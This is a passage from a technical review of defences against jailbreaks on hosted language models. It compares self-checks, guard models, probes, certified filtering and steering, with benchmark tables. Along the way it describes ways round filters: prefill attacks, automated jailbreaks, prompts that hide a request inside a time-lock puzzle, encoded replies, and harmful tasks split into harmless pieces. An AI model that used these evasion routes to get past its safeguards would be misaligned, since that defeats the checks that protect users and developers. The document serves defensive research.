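With the probe as the white-box method, self-examination's recovered share averages 0.97 (0.99 on AdvBench, 0.95 on JailbreakBench, 0.95 on HEx-PHI and 0.99 on StrongREJECT). The re-inserted header's share averages 0.87 (0.91, 0.85, 0.79 and 0.94, in the same order). Both did far better than deep alignment, even though it changes the model's weights. Deep alignment was also fragile, as its refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10% after 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions.

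The probe's larger advantage was on harmless questions, where self-examination raised about 50 times as many false alarms. The XSTest figures for the three checks count only what each check flagged. The model itself refused 14.0% of the questions, and a check can't undo those refusals, so the whole system would refuse at least that share with any of the three. If the checks flagged none of the questions the model refused, the total would be 34.6% with self-examination, 20.2% with the re-inserted header and 14.4% with the probe.

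The test may also overstate how well the probe works. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT model, and they took the harmful answers for the prefills from a GPT model they had fine-tuned to misbehave. The requests in the two sets differed, but the probe may have learned something about how GPT models write as well as about harm.

### Weaker models and ordinary jailbreaks

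The same team tested the defences against four automated jailbreaks that change only the user's message: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and TAP. AutoDAN produces more readable jailbreaks than GCG, and TAP extends PAIR by exploring many lines of revision at once. The checks ran every 25 tokens. These are the average attack success rates on 50 AdvBench requests, with recovered shares in brackets:

| Model | No defence | Self-examination | Re-inserted header | Header probe |
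|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 2.0% (0.99) | 4.5% (0.93) | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 0.5% (1.02) | 7.5% (0.92) | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 0.5% (1.02) | 19.5% (0.77) | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 62.5% (0.36) | 31.5% (0.71) | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 35.0% (0.66) | 60.0% (0.40) | 2.0% |

On the two Llama models and Gemma, a developer could have matched the probe by asking the model about its answer. On Qwen2.5 and Ministral, both methods that rely on the model's words missed many attacks, while the probe caught nearly all of them. These two models were also the easiest to jailbreak with no defence. Apparently, their hidden states distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, but their training to act on the difference was weaker. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern under prefills with a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where the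 re-inserted header did worse than on other models but the probe stayed near 100%.

Self-examination also failed on reasoning models, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to these models needing long outputs before they give a good verdict. This may matter less to a developer who can let the model finish reasoning, but a check limited to a few tokens that works on an older model could stop working when the provider upgrades the model.

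Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if any check flagged the answer, even if most of the answer had already been generated. This is fair for a developer who withholds the whole answer until the last check, but generous for one who shows the text as it is generated.

None of these tests was adaptive. Phute and colleagues used simple jailbreaks, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe tuning any attack to their defences. An attacker who knew about the check would look for an answer that is useful but doesn't appear harmful when the model reads it back, and the CodeAttack results suggest that such answers exist. An attacker who couldn't see the probe's score would find it harder to fool the probe by trial and error, but could still learn from which answers it stopped.

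### A second team's results

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues compared both forms of Any-Depth Alignment with their own white-box defence on four models. Two of these, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, were newer than any in the original tests. They took the 500-token prefills from a different model, an open one with its refusals removed, which makes this a useful check on whether the probe had learned one writer's style. The table averages attack success over StrongREJECT, AdvBench and HarmBench:

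| Model | No defence | Re-inserted header | Header probe | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.8% | 8.0% | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92.3% | 1.5% | 7.6% | 1.07 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.5% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.5% | 17.5% | 0.8% | 0.81 |

The probes for Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B were the originals, and they worked well on the new text, so style can't explain much of their success. On the other two models, the re-inserted header beat the probe. Yang and colleagues trained those two probes themselves because none had been released, so better training might close the gap. But a developer or provider who adopted the method for a new model would also have to train their own probe.

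The false refusal rates were much higher than the original paper reported, and they depended heavily on the judge. Each cell below gives the share of XSTest questions refused according to WildGuard, a guard model, and then according to a general-purpose DeepSeek model:

| Model | No defence | Re-inserted header | Header probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% / 6.8% | 40.8% / 11.6% | 8.4% / 6.8% |
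| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% / 9.2% | 37.6% / 18.8% | 60.4% / 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% / 4.4% | 48.0% / 20.4% | 40.8% / 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% / 2.8% | 25.6% / 12.4% | 21.2% / 3.2% |

Under the DeepSeek judge, the probe added at most 3.6 percentage points to the model's own false refusal rate, while the re-inserted header added between 4.8 and 16.0. Under WildGuard, both did badly on three of the four models. The setup was somewhat unfair to the re-inserted header, because Yang and colleagues matched its output against a broader list of refusal phrases on harmless questions than on harmful ones, which makes false alarms more likely without improving the catch rate. They were also promoting a competing defence. Even so, under both judges, the model refused more harmless questions with the re-inserted header than with no defence. The original XSTest figure of 6.2% understates this drawback to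 the header's good recovered shares.

### What happened in the Claude test

The most relevant result for hosted models is on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests when given a 100-token harmful prefill. Zhang and colleagues report that re-inserting the header restored refusals to over 95%, even with a 500-token prefill. With this defence, the refusal rate was at least 90% on all four request sets for prefills of up to 2,500 tokens.

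They had no access to the header itself, so their appendix describes a workaround. After the message containing the harmful prefill, they added another assistant message containing only the word "assistant". They used a word because the interface rejected empty assistant messages. They expected the provider's software to put a new header in front of it.

Claude probably received a single unfinished answer that ended with a stray "assistant", with no new header. According to Anthropic's documentation from September 2025, the month before the paper came out, the interface combines consecutive assistant turns into one. Anthropic's current reference has the same rule.

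The added word did affect refusals, but it is less certain why. It may have been enough because it is part of the header in many chat formats. In Llama-3.1, Zhang and colleagues found that the hidden state at this word separated harmful answers from harmless ones far better than the hidden state at a line break did. Alternatively, any strange interruption might have worked. Kwon restored refusals completely by replacing a hidden state at the start of the answer with one from harmless requests, apparently because this disrupted the continuation. Zhang and colleagues don't report adding an unrelated word to Claude's answer, a test that would have helped to separate these explanations.

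### What a developer can do with ordinary turns

The workaround needs the conversation to end with an assistant message, called a prefill, so a developer can't copy it on current Claude models. In 2025, Anthropic recommended prefills to developers for controlling the format of replies, although not with extended thinking, its reasoning mode. Laravel News reports that requests with a prefill return an error on Claude Opus 4.6. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a developer called cormierjohn reports that Opus 4.7, accessed through Databricks, returned an error requiring the conversation to end with a user message.

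Anthropic's current guide, *Using the Messages API*, is consistent with these reports but doesn't state the change outright. It still explains prefills, but its example uses the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, while all its other examples use Opus 5.5. Some other providers do accept prefills. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, from the documentation for LiteLLM, a library that connects to many providers, lists DeepSeek and Mistral. It also lists Anthropic, but only Anthropic's older models still accept prefills.

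Typing the header's marker tokens into a message doesn't usually help either, because providers block them or treat them as plain text. A developer can get a genuine header more simply by sending the original request, the draft answer as a completed assistant turn, and a new user message. The provider's software adds the header after that message, as it does for any reply. According to the same Anthropic guide, developers can include assistant messages that the model didn't write, as long as a user message follows.

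The developer can use the new message to ask whether the draft is harmful, which is self-examination within the conversation. Alternatively, the developer can just ask the model to continue and watch for a refusal, which roughly imitates the re-inserted header. Whether this second version works is a guess, since neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested a header that follows a neutral user message. The explicit question did well enough on Gemma and the Llama models that there is little reason to prefer the neutral message, except perhaps on a model like Qwen2.5 that judges its own text poorly.

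Checking in a fresh conversation, as Phute and colleagues did, keeps the attacker's message away from the checking model. But the checker then lacks context it may need, for instance to tell what a piece of code is for. A developer could also have a separate guard model do this check.

Anthropic's recent models also accept a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the one at the start. The message must come after a user turn, so a developer could place it after the check question to make clear that the question comes from the application. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a test version that applies only to the current turn, which would stop these messages from accumulating in a long conversation. None of the studies discussed here measured either feature as a defence, so a developer would have to test them.

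A provider's filter may also react to the draft before the model can answer the check question. On Anthropic's interface, such a refusal includes its own reason code and the policy category. A developer can treat the refusal as a positive result.

### Buffering and streaming

Most chat applications stream answers, showing the text as the model writes it. A check on the finished answer works only if the application buffers the text, holding it back until the check is complete. The pupil on the homework site would then wait for the whole answer and the check before seeing any text.

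A developer can shorten the wait by checking the answer in stages. The application sends the text so far for checking and releases each stretch once the check has passed. This needs no prefill, because the original call keeps running during the checks. With a check every 100 tokens, the pupil sees text about 100 tokens late, plus the time each check takes. If the application shows text without waiting, some harmful text will get through before the cut-off, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.

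Each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. With a check every 25 tokens, a 500-token answer gets 20 checks. If each check wrongly flags a harmless answer 1% of the time and the checks are independent, the answer has about an 18% chance of a false alarm. Successive checks read mostly the same text, so their mistakes will tend to coincide and the true figure will be lower. But the false alarm rate measured on finished answers could still be much lower than the rate in an application that checks in stages.

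The probe avoids much of the delay because it reuses calculations the model has already done for the conversation. Zhang and colleagues could run each check in about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer was. A developer's check is a separate call that sends the conversation again. At the September 2026 prices for Claude Fable 5.1, a 1,000-token answer to a 2,000-token conversation costs about 7 cents. Ten checks, one every 100 tokens, would send 25,500 tokens, costing about 26 cents at the full input price. Anthropic charges one fortieth as much for input it has recently processed and stored, which could bring this below 1 cent, plus the cost of storing new text and of the replies to the checks. Fable 5.1 also varies how much it reasons before each reply, and a developer can't switch this reasoning off, so even a yes-or-no check may take longer and cost more than generating one word would.

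## How much do outside filters add, and is there a limit to what they can do?

A filter runs outside the hosted model and allows or blocks requests going in or replies coming out. In self-examination, the protected model does its own checking. A developer can instead use a statistical test, a model trained to detect harm, a provider's moderation endpoint or a second general-purpose model.

### Perplexity tests, guard models and moderation endpoints

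Perplexity tests look for text that is unlikely to be ordinary language. A small language model calculates the probability of each token in a message given the tokens before it. For a message $x$ of $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Readable prose scores low and GCG's gibberish suffixes score very high, so the developer blocks any message above a threshold.

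Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SelfDefend*, set a perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in JailbreakBench. The filter let through only 3% of the GCG prompts they used against GPT-4, but every prompt from nine other attacks. Even the GCG result overstates how well the filter works, because the threshold was set using the same JailbreakBench requests to which GCG added its suffixes.

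Guard models classify text by its meaning. The best known is Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023. *Opir* (2026) describes it as a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned to label a text safe or unsafe under a policy covering six categories of harm. Later guard models were trained on far more data. *TRACE* (2026) lists 13,997 training examples for the first Llama Guard, 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard. Some newer models also accept the developer's own categories, so a homework site could add requests for leaked exam papers. Most guard models have downloadable weights and fewer than ten billion parameters, which makes them practical for a developer to run, but attackers can also download them and practise evading them.

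Where a filter draws the line between safe and unsafe depends partly on how it is configured. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", and *AprielGuard* (2025) tested Qwen3Guard in a strict mode that treats text with that label as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it as safe.

A moderation endpoint is a hosted service that does much the same job, but the provider chooses the categories and can replace the underlying model at any time. There is also less public evidence on endpoints. Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) left out OpenAI's endpoint and Anthropic's classifiers because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. *DecipherGuard* (2025) included OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard and two other filters, and applied ten attacks to 1,879 unsafe prompts. Llama Guard caught 81.6% of the original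 prompts but only 57.5% of the 18,790 resulting jailbreaks. The researchers' own filter, designed for jailbreaks, did better than the three existing filters they compared it with.

### Asking a second model about intent

A general-purpose model can also act as a filter without special training. In SelfDefend, the application sends each message to two models at once. One answers as usual, while the other receives the message inside a detection prompt and either quotes the harmful part or writes "No". The application releases the answer only after the second model writes "No".

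Wang and colleagues wrote two detection prompts. They used the direct prompt to ask the model which part of the message might break safety rules, and the intent prompt to ask it to summarise what the user really wants and then judge the summary. The table shows how many jailbreak prompts each filter let through when GPT-4 was the target. DrAttack splits a request into fragments and substitutes harmless words, and the Bengali prompts are harmful requests translated into Bengali.

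| Filter | GCG | PAIR | DrAttack | Bengali | Average of ten attacks | Ordinary requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity test | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 99.4% |
| Llama Guard | 41% | 43% | 98% | 95% | 66% | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 14% | 35% | 91% | 56% | 40% | 99.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 33% | 59% | 38% | 27% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4, direct prompt | 1% | 11% | 5% | 14% | 7% | 96.8% |
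| GPT-4, intent prompt | 8% | 21% | 13% | 30% | 15% | 99.5% |

Without a filter, the ten attacks had an average success rate of 31.5% against GPT-4. With the direct-prompt filter, an attack had to get past both the filter and GPT-4's own refusals, and the average fell to 5.0%. GPT-4 could evidently recognise many jailbreaks that it would otherwise have answered, which fits the earlier evidence that models often detect harm without acting on it. Bengali was an exception, since the filter let through 14% of Bengali requests but GPT-4 alone gave unsafe answers to only 7.6%.

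The choice of prompt mattered more on GPT-3.5, a weaker model, where the direct prompt reduced average attack success only from 65.5% to 59.8%, while the intent prompt reduced it to 23.6%. In all but the Bengali test, Wang and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the rates without a filter are probably too high. The filters' pass rates in the table don't depend on this scoring method.

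Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B to imitate GPT-4's verdicts on 38,961 prompts. Across all the target models, the version trained on the intent prompt let through 18.4% of attacks, compared with 66.1% for the original Llama Guard, which has the same base model. They attribute the advantage to looking for the harmful aim instead of judging the whole text. Learning from GPT-4's verdicts probably helped too.

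SafeDecoding, which changes token probabilities, was the only white-box method in these tests, and it left Llama-2-7B with a higher average attack success rate (68%) than no defence (58%). The tests therefore can't show how much a good white-box method would have added.

In three of four setups, SelfDefend also added no delay to more than 95% of ordinary requests, because its check finished before the answer did. But this counts only the time to the complete answer. In an application that streams its replies, a pupil would still have to wait for the check before seeing the first word.

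### How good are current guard models?

Young compared ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Most came from published collections, but Young wrote 145 new ones, usually presenting the request as business or research. These are the results for five of the models:

| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy on published prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
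|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

The drop on new prompts suggests that some guard models have learned what published test prompts look like, perhaps because those prompts were in their training data. But the new set is small and its labels are debatable. One prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), and a guard model that lets it through is arguably right. Young reports very high agreement among the labellers, but they could have agreed on a standard that was too strict. The 33.8% therefore partly measures disagreement about what counts as harmful.

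The same doubt applies to Llama Guard 3, which let through 27% of attacks in Wang and colleagues' test on GPT-4 and 78% of harmful prompts in Young's. Every attack in the first test contained a harmful request, but Young's set included hundreds of jailbreaks collected from the web, some of which may have been role-play templates without one. A model trained to detect harmful content could reasonably classify such a template as safe, although a developer might still want to block it.

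Young also found that two guard models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Young warns that this turns a defence into a source of harmful text, but that can happen only if the application shows users the guard model's output. A developer can avoid the problem by blocking any message for which the guard model doesn't return a valid verdict.

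Plain harmful requests are much easier to filter. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (November 2026) tested a filter called Jev that gives each request a harmfulness score. It blocked 517 of the 520 requests in AdvBench and 181 of the 200 unsafe ones in XSTest. It also blocked 24 of XSTest's harmless questions, which is about 10% if the test used the standard set of 250. Those questions contain alarming words by design, so Jev should block a smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary traffic.

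### Requests or replies?

A request filter can stop a message before the developer pays for an answer, or it can run while the model is writing. Its main weakness is that the attacker writes every word it checks. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that attacks such as DrAttack, which hide their aim in harmless-looking text, are hard to catch at this stage. A reply filter must wait for the model's answer, but it can then check that answer directly, and Llama Guard can judge the request and the answer together.

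Reply filters work best when the developer can list exactly what a reply must not contain. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. A filter that searched each reply for the known secret strings allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. Developers can't make such a list for harmful instructions, because there are endless ways to write them. Even for secrets, a plain string search would miss one spelled backwards, so the zero-leak result depends on which attacks the researchers tried.

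Reply filters are much less reliable on harmful answers. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested defences only on jailbreaks that had already produced an unsafe reply from the target model. AutoDefense, which checks only replies, caught 47.3% of them. Defences that also filter requests caught a smaller share at the reply stage, but their reply filters received only the attacks that the request filter had missed.

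If a request filter misses a share $m_1$ of attacks and a reply filter misses a share $m_2$ of those that remain, together they miss a share $m_1 m_2$ of all attacks. Suppose the request filter misses 20% and the reply filter, tested alone, misses 50%. Multiplying these gives 10%, but the attacks that get past the request filter may also be unusually hard for the reply filter. If it misses 70% of those, the pair misses 14%.

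Running both stages on every message is slow and uses many tokens. In *GuardrailAgent*, the request stage took 6.8 seconds and about 10,000 tokens on average, and the reply stage added 3.6 seconds and about 5,700 tokens. That system uses language-model agents for its checks, so a small guard model would need far less time and computation. A developer can also check only some replies. One tested version of Jev blocks requests with high scores, answers those with low scores, and checks the reply only when the request's score falls in between.

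### A guarantee against added text

The results so far come from tests against particular attacks. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved a guarantee for every attack of a certain kind. Their method, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the end of a message one at a time, runs a filter on each shortened version, and blocks the message if the filter flags any version.

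Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the filter flags a text $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $E_i(x)$ be the text left after deleting the last $i$ tokens. With at most $d$ deletions, the result of erase-and-check is

$$\text{EC}_d(x) = \max_{0 \le i \le d} F(E_i(x))$$

Now suppose that an attacker takes a harmful prompt $P$ and adds a suffix $\alpha$ of $l$ tokens, where $l \le d$. Deleting exactly $l$ tokens from the end leaves $P$, so one of the texts that the filter checks is the original prompt. Therefore

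$$\text{EC}_d(P+\alpha) \ge F(E_l(P+\alpha)) = F(P)$$

If the filter catches the bare prompt, erase-and-check catches it with any suffix of up to $d$ tokens. Over a set of harmful prompts, the method's catch rate under such attacks is therefore at least the filter's catch rate with no attack. This let Kumar and colleagues certify the method without running any jailbreaks. The certified rate on AdvBench was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they had trained for the task.

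The same argument works if the attacker inserts text elsewhere, but the number of texts to check grows quickly. For a message of 30 tokens, which is about 20 words, the numbers are:

| Text the attacker may add | Growth in the number of checks | Checks for a 30-token message |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | $d$ | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | $nd$ | 411 |
| Up to 6 tokens scattered anywhere | $n^d$ | 768,212 |

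On a fast graphics processor, the DistilBERT version averaged 0.3 seconds per prompt when checking for one block of up to 30 tokens, and 28 seconds when checking for six scattered tokens. For a pasted 1,000-token essay, six scattered tokens would require more than a quadrillion checks.

Each extra check is another chance to block a harmless message, as with repeated checks on a reply. Erase-and-check blocked only about 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 deletions from the end. But deleting words can change a question's meaning. A pupil who asks "How do I make a bomb calorimeter?" wants to build a device that measures the heat of combustion, but deleting the last word leaves "How do I make a bomb?", which any filter should flag.

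The guarantee doesn't cover rephrasing, because it requires the original prompt to appear word for word inside the attack. If someone rewrites the request as a scene in a novel, no set of deletions will recover $P$. The guarantee also doesn't cover a role-play jailbreak that adds several hundred words around an intact request, because the added text is far longer than any practical value of $d$. The 92% is an average over AdvBench, and an attacker can fail less often by choosing a request that the filter misses even without a suffix.

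Kumar and colleagues also describe versions that need less computation but don't provide the guarantee. One version, which checks a random 30% of the shortened texts, caught more than 90% of attacks and took 0.03 seconds per prompt. They had optimised these attacks against the DistilBERT filter itself, which missed every attack with a 20-token suffix when it checked only the full prompt.

### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

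Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no good enough request filter exists.

Let $G$ be any program that writes a wide variety of innocent prompts. The main theorem states that there is another program $G'$, about as fast as $G$, whose prompts can make some language model $M'$ produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than $M'$ can distinguish these prompts from those written by $G$. If such a filter lets through 98% of the innocent prompts, it must also let through about 98% of the harmful ones.

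The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a chosen amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The usual example takes $n = pq$, the product of two large secret primes, and a random number $r$, and asks for

$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

The only known way to find $s$ without knowing $p$ and $q$ is to square $r$ $t$ times in sequence, because each squaring needs the result of the last. The person who made the puzzle knows $p$ and $q$ and so has a shortcut, because powers of $r$ repeat with period $(p-1)(q-1)$. For example, with $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the slow way reaches 16 after ten squarings modulo 77. The shortcut gets the same answer by reducing the exponent $2^{10} = 1024$ modulo 60, which leaves 4, and then calculating $2^4 = 16$.

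The construction goes like this:

1. $G'$ makes a puzzle and uses the shortcut to find its solution $s$.
2. It encrypts a harmful request $m$, using $s$ as the key.
3. It converts the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random.
4. It writes a prompt in the same way as $G$, but uses those bits wherever $G$ would use random numbers to choose the next token. The result is ordinary, innocent-looking text.
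5. $M'$ knows how $G$ chooses tokens, so it can work backwards from the text to the bits.
6. $M'$ solves the puzzle by repeated squaring, decrypts $m$ and answers it. If the decryption fails, it treats the prompt as a normal one.

The value of $t$ is small enough for $M'$ to finish the squaring but too large for the filter to do so. A fast filter that recognised these prompts could also quickly tell a locked puzzle from random bits, which the assumption rules out.

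Ball and colleagues extend the result to show that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter with a realistic running time can recognise the prompts, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. They also prove that filters that rewrite prompts can fail if a hidden watermark in the text could survive the same edits, so paraphrasing isn't a general solution. For filters that check replies, they prove that for any model, there is a similar model and a definition of harm under which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful replies from safe ones.

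They conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe, and that "black-box access to the LLM will not suffice".

### What the theorem implies for real models

The theorem shows that some models are impossible to protect with a fast request filter, but not that any particular hosted model is one of them. $M'$ contains a procedure for finding and solving hidden puzzles, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a procedure. Ball and colleagues accept that $M'$ may behave in a contrived way, but reply that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch every attack, but it doesn't help a developer estimate how many the filter will miss.

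Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), however, describes a practical attack inspired by this line of work. It disguised requests in a puzzle that the model could solve but its filter could not, and it worked on Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The attack used no real cryptography, and its prompts didn't pass for ordinary text, so a developer could block messages that the filter can't interpret. A homework site would lose very little by doing this. The rule wouldn't stop the attack in the theorem, because those prompts look normal.

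The main theorem also requires the filter to be much weaker than the model, so it doesn't apply when a developer uses an equally capable model as the filter, as SelfDefend did with GPT-4. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would need aligning too, and that anyone who trusted it could use it in place of the original model. The SelfDefend results weaken this objection, because GPT-4 was better at detecting jailbreaks than at refusing them, so a second copy can be useful even if it is no more trustworthy than the first. But the copy also needs enough computing time, because a filter that must give a one-word verdict can't do the long calculation that a reasoning model might do before answering.

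The theorem on reply filters matters less for jailbreaks than it first appears, because an attacker who wants instructions needs a reply that a person can read, and a filter can read it too. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that reply filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

Because $M'$ does the decryption itself, a white-box probe could in principle look for the harmful request in the hidden states after that step, without repeating the squaring. The theorem gives a reason why access to a model's internals could help, but it doesn't prove that probes would work, since someone could design a model to conceal the request from them.

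A more recent proof has had more publicity but gives less support for a limit on filters. In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a result by one of its scientists that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. However, the unprovable statement in the proof is that no program shorter than a certain length can output a given prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without proving this. The proof also doesn't require the filter to let useful messages through. Without that requirement the conclusion is false, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak. It is still sensible to follow NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the filters,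 and plan for recovery when one fails.

### Encoded answers and harmless parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, made two earlier arguments that don't rely on puzzles. One concerns encoded replies. Suppose a filter permits a reply $y$ and forbids a reply $x$. Some reversible code always exists that turns $x$ into $y$, so if the model can apply any code the user describes, the user can receive $y$ and decode it into $x$. A filter that checks only the reply can't distinguish an ordinary $y$ from an encoded $x$, so it can be certain of stopping $x$ only if it also forbids $y$. The same reasoning applies to every permitted reply, so the filter must permit everything or nothing.

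In the extreme case, a filter permits only two replies, such as "yes" and "no", and the user extracts a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations, and the model would have to produce exactly the same hidden text in each. A provider or developer should notice the attempt long before it finished.

A more general objection is that Glukhov and colleagues' strict result covers filters that judge only the model's reply. A filter that also reads the request has more to go on, because the instructions for the code usually arrive there. Glukhov and colleagues partly concede this, but respond that a classic theorem about computer programs makes it impossible to predict in general what arbitrary instructions will do. But a homework site doesn't need to predict this, because it can refuse any request to encode an answer, though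 it will occasionally turn away a pupil with a question about ciphers.

The other argument, which is harder to answer, concerns what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. A user divides a harmful task into harmless parts, asks for them in separate conversations, and then puts them together. The paper's example is malicious software made of functions that ordinary programs also use. Each request and reply is acceptable when judged separately.

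Glukhov and colleagues point out that the attacker must know how to divide the task and combine the results. When that is the difficult part, the model has contributed less. They recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as monitoring users and limiting what untrusted ones can do. A developer whose users have accounts can look for suspicious combinations across conversations, which a filter on single messages can't do. But an attacker can spread the parts over several accounts, or over several companies' models so that no single developer has all of them.

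White-box access wouldn't solve this problem either. If the request in each conversation is harmless, the hidden states may contain no sign of the larger plan, leaving a probe with nothing to detect. The tests described so far also wouldn't count this as a jailbreak, because the model never gives an answer it should have refused.

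## What do hidden states add, and can they be borrowed from an open model?

An outside filter can use only the text of a conversation. A provider can also read the model's hidden states to detect harm, change them while the model runs, or retrain the model so that harmful requests produce different hidden states. A developer can do all of this to an open model on their own machine, but changing that model's hidden states or retraining it has no effect on the hosted model, so only reading the open model's hidden states can help defend the hosted one.

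### Probes

The simplest probes are linear, like the one that reads the re-inserted header. At token $t$, a linear probe estimates the probability of harm as

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = w^\top h_t + b$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. The state $(2, 1)$ gives $z = 2$, or an 88% probability of harm, and the state $(0, 1)$ gives $z = -2$, or 12%. Fitting $w$ and $b$ to labelled conversations doesn't change the model itself.

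Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already computed $h_t$. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a four-billion-parameter guard model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to stop an answer partway through is harder than the formula suggests. The labels apply to whole conversations, but a harmful answer often opens with the same words as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average $z$ over 16 tokens, which keeps one odd token from raising an alarm, and give each position $t$ in a conversation the weight

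$$a_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_s \exp(\bar z_s/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. With $\tau = 1$, a position scoring 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one scoring −4. The probe can then call a harmless opening harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation is expensive. Each change reduced attack success, and the two together reduced it most.

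Long prompts cause a different problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed among very long stretches of code. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. The probe the researchers chose for further tests takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, and it missed only 3%. But taking a maximum over a very long text gives more chances for a false alarm. Another probe, which used the highest-scoring single tokens, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

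### Steering towards refusal

Steering changes the hidden states during the model's run. The usual method collects hidden states from prompts that the model refused, $D_r$, and prompts that it answered, $D_c$, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{h \in D_r} h - \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{h \in D_c} h$$

It then adds this refusal direction to the hidden states at chosen layers, with a strength $\lambda$:

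$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaSteer* that steering every prompt toward refusal also makes the model refuse harmless ones. Safety instructions have the same weakness. One remedy is to steer only when the hidden state resembles those of known harmful prompts, but the result then depends on a detector and its threshold.

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the prompt:

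$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

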